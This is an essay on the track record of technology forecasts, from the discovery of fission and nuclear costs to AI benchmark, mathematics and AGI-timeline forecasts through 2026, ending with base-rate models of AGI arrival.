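In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used much more energy than it produced.

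The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, or whether any would.

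Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. That year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. Fermi received a Nobel Prize on 10 December 1938, partly for the supposed new elements. On 21 December, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to suggest withdrawing the patent. The next day, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted a paper reporting that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium.

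Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split in two. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about four from burning an atom of carbon. By the spring of 1939, laboratories in Paris and New York had found that each split also released two or more neutrons, which made uranium the element Szilard had been looking for.

A forecaster in 1937 could hardly have predicted when any of this would happen. One who took Szilard seriously might have given a 2% chance each year that somebody would find a suitable element. That would have put the median date for the discovery alone at 1971, with about a 4% chance of it happening within two years. It came in the second year. The forecast would have looked foolish afterwards, but nothing known in 1937 clearly justified a higher figure, and Szilard himself had almost given up.

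By the middle of 1939 a forecaster had much more evidence, though experts still disagreed. Szilard recalled that early that year Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Niels Bohr thought a bomb impractical because it would need uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, and separating enough of it would mean turning the whole country into a factory. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was possible.

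The US government's first grant for fission research, in early 1940, was $6,000. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, which produced half a watt. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or more than $35 billion in today's money, and at its peak it employed around 130,000 people. More than four-fifths of the money went on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, so Bohr was nearly right that making a bomb would require turning the country into a factory. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than seven years after the Berlin experiment that revealed fission. Because of the war, fission got the kind of crash programme that the planners of fusion power costed but never received.

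People remember Rutherford's remark because uranium happened to prove him wrong, and forget the many searches that found nothing, so his case is poor evidence that experts who dismiss a technology are usually wrong. Some apparent discoveries also fail. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had achieved fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water, and anyone who treated this like the discovery of fission in 1938 would have expected cheap power within a few years. The difference was soon clear, because several laboratories had confirmed fission within weeks of hearing about it, while most of those that tried to repeat the Utah experiment saw nothing.

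### Nuclear plants that became dearer

Fission reactors should have benefited from both mechanisms. Physicists had found the missing fact, and utilities in several countries built dozens of plants, which gave engineers many chances to learn. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use, on a satellite. From then on, the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants varied a great deal but generally rose two- or threefold, according to Farmer and Lafond, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000.

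The cost of building nuclear plants also rose in France, though less steeply than in the United States, despite a single state-owned utility building standard designs in series. South Korea reduced its costs, so the increases were not inevitable. Plants had become larger and more complicated, and American regulators often changed safety rules during construction. Engineers can learn to build more cheaply when output doubles, but other changes can raise costs by more than this learning saves.

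The discovery of fission made a bomb possible for a government willing to pay almost any price. A nuclear power station, however, has to compete with coal on cost, and neither Hahn's experiment nor Fermi's reactor showed whether it could.

Forecasters nevertheless kept underestimating the cost of American nuclear plants. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades the forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three. By the late 1970s, plotting the costs of finished plants instead of relying on estimates for planned ones would have shown that costs were rising. The same method would have shown solar panels getting cheaper long before the IEA's 2015 Outlook. It would not have helped with either technology in the late 1950s, because neither had a cost record yet.

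## AI results that came sooner than forecast

Since about 2016, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would gain new abilities. Their largest errors have been on tests that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming problems. They have been more accurate about the wider economy, where little has changed so far, and some expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did.

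### Go

A typical position in the board game Go offers about 250 legal moves, roughly seven times as many as in chess, so looking four moves ahead means examining nearly four billion sequences. In the summer of 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

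AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Coulom had forecast that this would take ten years. It took less than two, a slip ratio of about 0.2.

DeepMind's engineers trained neural networks on about 30 million positions from human games and then had the program play against itself, so it learned which moves were worth examining. Early chess programmers had instead written rules of thumb to limit the search. Coulom was extrapolating from programs that lacked DeepMind's method. By December 2014, seven months after his guess, two research groups had published networks that predicted experts' moves roughly half the time. As with DNA sequencing in 2007, the new method researchers were testing was a better guide to future progress than the old method's record.

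### MATH and the 2021 contest

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. The MATH benchmark, published in 2021, contains problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, and the benchmark's creators thought that making models larger would not, by itself, raise the score much.

In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, predicted the best scores AI models would achieve by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected a score of about 13% and thought one above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional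 knowledge, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%.

The superforecasters would have looked much better on MATH if the deadline had been one day earlier, because Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50%, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Google trained Minerva on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

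Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

### Mixed results before 2023

Grace's surveys asked AI researchers when they expected AI to reach particular milestones. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and found that six had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. Planned Obsolescence notes that progress was slower than researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

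Grace repeated the questions in 2022. Alexander found that nine milestones had come early and none late, but he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024, so nothing could have been late yet. The dates by which researchers gave each milestone a 10% chance provide a fairer test. If they were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones at most should have come before those dates, but eight did. Some had already happened when Grace sent out the survey, including a poker program's victory over leading professionals in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that researchers had put four to ten years away.

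Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem and would have chosen the same number in any year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical milestone moved back three years.

Other forecasts from this period were not consistently too slow. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of these, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the distribution, and overall they were. But benchmark scores tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and numbers of research papers tended to be lower. Economic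 measures, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly lower than forecast, a difference that chance could explain.

Prieto warns against reading too much into the contrast. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasters also did only slightly better than someone who treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely.

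Forecasters underestimated how quickly spending on AI training would grow. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, both superforecasters and AI experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. In April 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people. Most had found the survey through its newsletter or social media posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The figures in brackets include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

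| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
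| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish scores that made their models look dangerous.

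Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the true total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure they were given. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the old figure explains around 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than respondents expected, at about 4.8-fold.

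### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did much worse on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of hard competitive programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. The site regularly changes its problems, which may explain the difference.

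Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents, who had several months' less evidence than Todd, had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

The panel also forecast time horizons, which the research organisation METR publishes. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours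 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. The experts' two median forecasts imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months, then take three or four years to grow by about the same factor again. The IEA's solar forecasts assumed a similar sudden slowdown. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three forecasts are still unresolved.

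*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, so Cowen's forecast was much closer on that benchmark.

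### Who underestimated AI, and why

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

The ranking is only roughly right. Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than the experts, and the three panel groups gave similar forecasts on mathematics. Todd also writes that AI had already reached the horizon most people expected for the end of 2026. The Mythos result exceeded the public's median but was slightly below the medians of the other two groups. Todd also uses the phrase "almost everyone" in his title, although the AI Digest respondents were about right on several benchmarks. He had argued in March 2025 that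 AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to find that others' forecasts were too slow, though he also reports his own misses.

Todd traces his slow forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster rise in benchmark scores since 2024 would last. One mistake was that he often chose a figure halfway between this fast trend and the older, slower one. Suppose an ability doubles every four months on the fast trend and every year on the slow one. After two years, it will have grown 64-fold or fourfold. A forecaster who chooses the midpoint will predict four doublings, or 16-fold growth, and will be wrong by a factor of four whichever trend continues. Giving a probability for each trend would be more useful.

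AI progress continued on the fast trend, so anyone who had forecast a pace between that trend and a slower one predicted too little progress on many benchmarks at once. These misses aren't independent, because they came from the same assumption.

Todd's other mistake was to misread percentages. When a model's score goes from 2% to 4%, it has doubled the number of problems it can solve. Todd says he should have treated this as the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%, so a better scale for the whole range is the log-odds of the score *p*:

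log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, going from 10% to 20% is the same distance as going from 80% to 90%. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected MATH scores to rise from 7% to 13%, or about 0.7 units. Scores actually rose to 50%, or 2.6 units, nearly four times as far as expected.

Forecasters who use log-odds still have to choose which past scores to extrapolate from. FrontierMath scores went from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend in log-odds gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But starting the trend from o3's 24%, only about a month after the 2%, would have given about 55%.

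### Mathematics in 2026

The largest miss was on unsolved problems in mathematics. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to VentureBeat, the median forecast in Grace's 2023 survey was that AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem of this kind, which meant 2050. In the December 2024 survey, after a year of rapid progress, the median date was about 2054, four years later than before.

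LEAP's experts were somewhat less pessimistic. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, so some were much closer than the median.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The solution came 21 months after a survey in which the median researcher expected it to take about 29 years, so the slip ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) was about 0.06.

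On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% fully solved the problem and another 27% solved special cases. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "was complete science fiction".

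On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge had guided the search, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore meets LEAP's wording, "solve or substantially assist", but would be a weaker example of AI solving a problem alone.

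The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

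Lists of solved problems do not show how often AI fails. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a controlled test of five models on the same 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model and no human help. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Forecasters should use these rates to estimate how reliably AI can do research. The low rates don't make the 2054 forecast any more accurate, because it required only that AI solve one famous problem.

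Very few people predicted this. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected new ideas to be much harder for it than difficult problems with known answers. He credits the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt with predicting the breakthrough in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were too fast

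Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's biggest problem to rise about fivefold in 2025, to 2%. It rose by about half, to 0.6%. Some respondents thought job losses or fears about AI safety would cause a sudden jump. Most of them probably gave the question little thought and chose a round number, as Epoch AI suggests.

Some company leaders also expected results too soon. AI Forecast Ledger is a website that grades prominent predictions. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's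 claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The website picks "the loudest" predictions, so its list can't show how accurate company leaders usually are. Altman had also written only that agents "may" join the workforce, so his prediction is hard to mark wrong.

Political forecasts have failed more often than technical ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but that most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nardo thinks forecasters did well on capabilities by extending steady trends, which often can't be done for politics.

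*AI 2027* also predicted faster technical progress than has occurred. In a July update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 75% as fast as predicted. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

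### Output and jobs

People have taken up AI at work slightly faster than most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected. They thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters and Todd also expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd finds no large effect on either.

AI companies can beat revenue forecasts and still be small compared with the economy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. That is about 0.3% of US output, and some of the money comes from customers abroad. If revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as it did in 2025, it would equal 10% of US output in a little over two years. Growth will probably slow before then, but today's share is weak evidence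 that AI revenue will stay small compared with the economy.

Forecasters deserve only modest credit for being right about output and jobs, because "no large change within two years" is a safe forecast for almost any new technology. Many who made that forecast also expected AI to be much weaker than it is now. Anyone who thought the economy would stay the same because AI would still be poor at mathematics and programming reached a correct forecast from a false premise.

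### Are benchmark surprises evidence about transformative AI?

A surprising result isn't necessarily strong evidence about a larger question. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. How much the proofs of 2026 should change that figure depends on how much more likely they were if transformative AI was going to arrive by 2040 than if it was not. If they were four times as likely, the figure should rise to 50%. If they were twice as likely, it should rise to 33%, and if they were equally likely, it should stay at 20%. Whether the forecaster had given the proofs a 10% or a 1% chance doesn't affect this calculation.

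One reason to think the proofs are strong evidence is that sceptics used to propose this test themselves. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have said that AI solving Millennium problems "will be the time to panic". This is his memory of a common attitude, not a recorded forecast, but people who choose a test in advance can't fairly dismiss it once AI passes. Open problems also avoid a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, whose answers may have been in a model's training data.

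However, a computer can often check the answer in mathematics and programming, which isn't true of most work. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench tasks are short and provide clear feedback, unlike AI research on millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that AI could take over that research. The October proofs also haven't changed anything outside mathematics yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for them, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

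The AI Digest results also suggest that benchmark forecasts and AI timelines are only loosely connected. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting the 2025 benchmarks than those who expected it later. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think high scores mean little for the economy. Epoch AI cites the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, as someone who disagrees with short timelines for this reason.

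LEAP's panelists have treated benchmark surprises as fairly weak evidence about AI's long-term impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By the second survey, they had seen AI far exceed their forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but not the proofs that came in the autumn. In the spring survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040.

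Forecasts of how much people use AI may be a better test. The median LEAP expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the panel began. If AI were to transform the economy by then, the actual share should be much higher. If capabilities keep beating forecasts but use at work does not, the early benchmark results will have been poor evidence about transformative AI.

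## Whether past misses are a reason to expect AI late

People often answer a forecast of transformative AI by pointing to fusion power, robotaxis or the AI researchers of the 1960s. Their argument rests on three claims:

1. Forecasts of major technologies are usually too early.
2. Forecasts of transformative AI belong in the same class.
3. When most forecasts in a class were too early, anyone using a new one should move its date later.

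If all three are true, the dates that forecasters now give for transformative AI are probably too early.

### Brooks's argument from driverless cars

Rodney Brooks made a version of this argument from driverless cars alone. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before cars drive themselves. Chris Urmson had hoped that his son wouldn't need a driving licence in 2020, but by 2019 he was saying that driverless cars would spread "over the next 30 to 50 years", or between 2049 and 2069. A survey had put AGI at around 2050. Brooks thought driving was a very low bar for AGI, so he concluded that even seemingly sober experts were wildly optimistic.

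The argument depends on what Urmson meant. A reader replied with another interview from 2019, in which Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years" and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, Urmson's range describes wide adoption, but Brooks's argument depends on when a machine could first do the driving. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant cars that can drive anywhere. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone about five years after the interview, which fits Urmson's forecast of small-scale deployments, though its cars still drive only in areas it has mapped.

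Even if Urmson's dates were right for cars that can drive anywhere, they would not settle the date of AGI. If AGI includes driving, someone who expects AGI in 2035 and fully driverless cars in 2060 is contradicting themselves, but they can fix that by expecting the cars sooner. Urmson was forecasting what engineers working on cars would achieve, and he may not have considered what would happen if somebody built AGI first. Many current definitions of AGI cover only non-physical work, so a machine could meet them without being able to drive.

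### What the track records show

Showing that forecasts of major technologies are usually too early would require scoring a large and fair sample of them. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found little he could learn from. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard of reliability given. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and hardly any had reason to expect that someone would check. Muehlhauser noticed that people who argue about long-range forecasting mostly exchange anecdotes, listing successes if they think it works and failures if they don't.

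Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to get better evidence. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) aimed to check at least 400 forecasts but treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd scores. A 1975 forecast listed the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, and Mullins counted it as 13 years wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. Another forecast was that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which gives no arrival date to score. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

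An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), bears more directly on whether forecasts run early. It found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would need as to underestimate it. If that holds generally, technology forecasts are not usually too early. However, the sample left out the vaguest promises, because a forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time frame to be included, as New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) explains. The 2013 study also tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

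Two other studies seem to support the claim. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, and that most of the other innovations had not happened by 2000. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were on the way to doing so.

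But a prediction that something will happen by 2000 can be wrong only if it happens later. If the innovation arrives in 1970, the judges count a success. The judges also never see the technologies that Kahn and Wiener left off the list because they seemed too distant. Brooks's "not before" dates have the opposite bias. Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so being sceptical didn't make forecasters more accurate.

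### Scoring the science-fiction writers

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who were not famous for having been right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and graded each one. The table covers predictions for thirty or more years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses, while the last column counts them as failures.

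| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive because many of his correct predictions were far from obvious in 1964. He argues that if AI forecasts are even as good as Asimov's, people should take them seriously. One reader objected that predictions about AI are much more dramatic than any in this sample.

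The scores also depend on who does the grading. Arb first accepted Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, then changed its mind when a reader of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong objected. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model regrade ten of Asimov's predictions. It gave the same score as Arb for seven, and its scores were generally harsher.

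Most of these predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the writer's average. The study is therefore better evidence of whether people can foresee what will become possible than of whether they get the timing right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did give dates, and Karnofsky cites two projects that scored his predictions. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, about as many were true or partly true as false. Of those he made for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

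Timing errors may depend on who is forecasting. *Futurism’s Track Record* reports an impression, formed by reading many old predictions, that futurists judge feasibility well but often expect things too soon, while educated opinion in the same periods almost always underestimated what would become feasible. This impression isn't based on a count, but it fits the record of solar power, where the enthusiasts were closer than the official agencies. If it's right, a reader should move an enthusiast's date later and may need to move a sceptic's date earlier.

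### Why builders' dates run early

People who are building a technology have particular reasons to expect it too soon. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take despite knowing how similar projects went. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days and took 55, a slip ratio of 1.6. They had pictured the work going to plan and given little thought to what had delayed their earlier projects.

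People who predicted how long someone else would take did not share this optimism. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust the dates that AI company leaders give for their own products, but a weaker reason to distrust a panel of economists and professional forecasters who are not building AI themselves.

Competition for money can make dates too early even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams want to build a machine that will take ten years, and their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the right answer, with a standard deviation of three years. If an investor backs the team with the earliest date, that team's estimate will be about 5.4 years on average. The project will have a slip ratio of nearly 2, even though the ten teams were right on average. A journalist who quotes only the earliest forecast misleads readers in the same way.

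Incentives can also push forecasts later. A professor who predicts upheaval within five years risks looking foolish if it doesn't happen, while one who predicts it for 2070 will probably never have to explain a mistake. Commenting on Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong, johnswentworth argued that people who write AI surveys and research reports care partly about looking respectable, and that this makes their forecasts less accurate.

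Bold failures are also easier to remember than cautious forecasts. Simon, Good and Minsky are famous for predicting dates that were too early, but hardly anyone quotes the more cautious computer scientists surveyed in 1972. Technologies drop off lists of broken promises when they arrive, so a list made today includes only those that haven't arrived.

### Which forecasts are like AI forecasts?

A reader could correct a forecast of transformative AI in ten years by multiplying the ten years by the slip ratio from an earlier case. Simon's forecast for computer chess had a slip ratio of 4, which would give forty years. Urmson's goal, judged by the San Francisco taxi service, had a ratio of 2, which would give twenty. The IEA's 2018 solar forecast had a ratio of about 0.3, which would give about three, and Coulom's guess about Go had a ratio of 0.2, which would give two.

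Larger samples don't remove the problem. Albright's panel judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts good and timely, but the figure for computers and communications was about 80%. Forecasters who class AI with computing will therefore see little need for a correction, while those who class it with technologies that were supposed to transform society will see more. AI belongs to both classes, so choosing between them requires a reason to think that whatever made one class early or late also applies to AI.

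### Seventy years without success

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and seventy years later nobody has built a machine that can do everything people can. This is separate evidence from the failed forecasts, because it would be true even if Simon had never made a prediction. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out how much such a wait should lower expectations. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one report a year, saying how much effort researchers had put in and whether they had built AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

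The model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the person gives it a chance *p*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds, known as the hazard rate, is:

hazard rate = 1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

This generalises a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has always risen before. Laplace's rule amounts to setting *p* at 1/2. With 70 failed years, the hazard rate is then 1/72, or about 1.4% a year. The chance of getting through the next ten years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 12%. More generally, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is:

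*m* / (*n* + 1/*p* + *m* − 1)

Setting *p* at 1/2 is hard to defend because it implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as a central choice, and bases them on several reference classes. The table applies some of these to the end of 2026.

| Basis for the first-year chance | *p* | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
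|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Ambitious goals of research fields, optimistic view | 1/50 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Ambitious goals of research fields, cautious view | 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Ambitious goals of research fields, lowest plausible | 1/3000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

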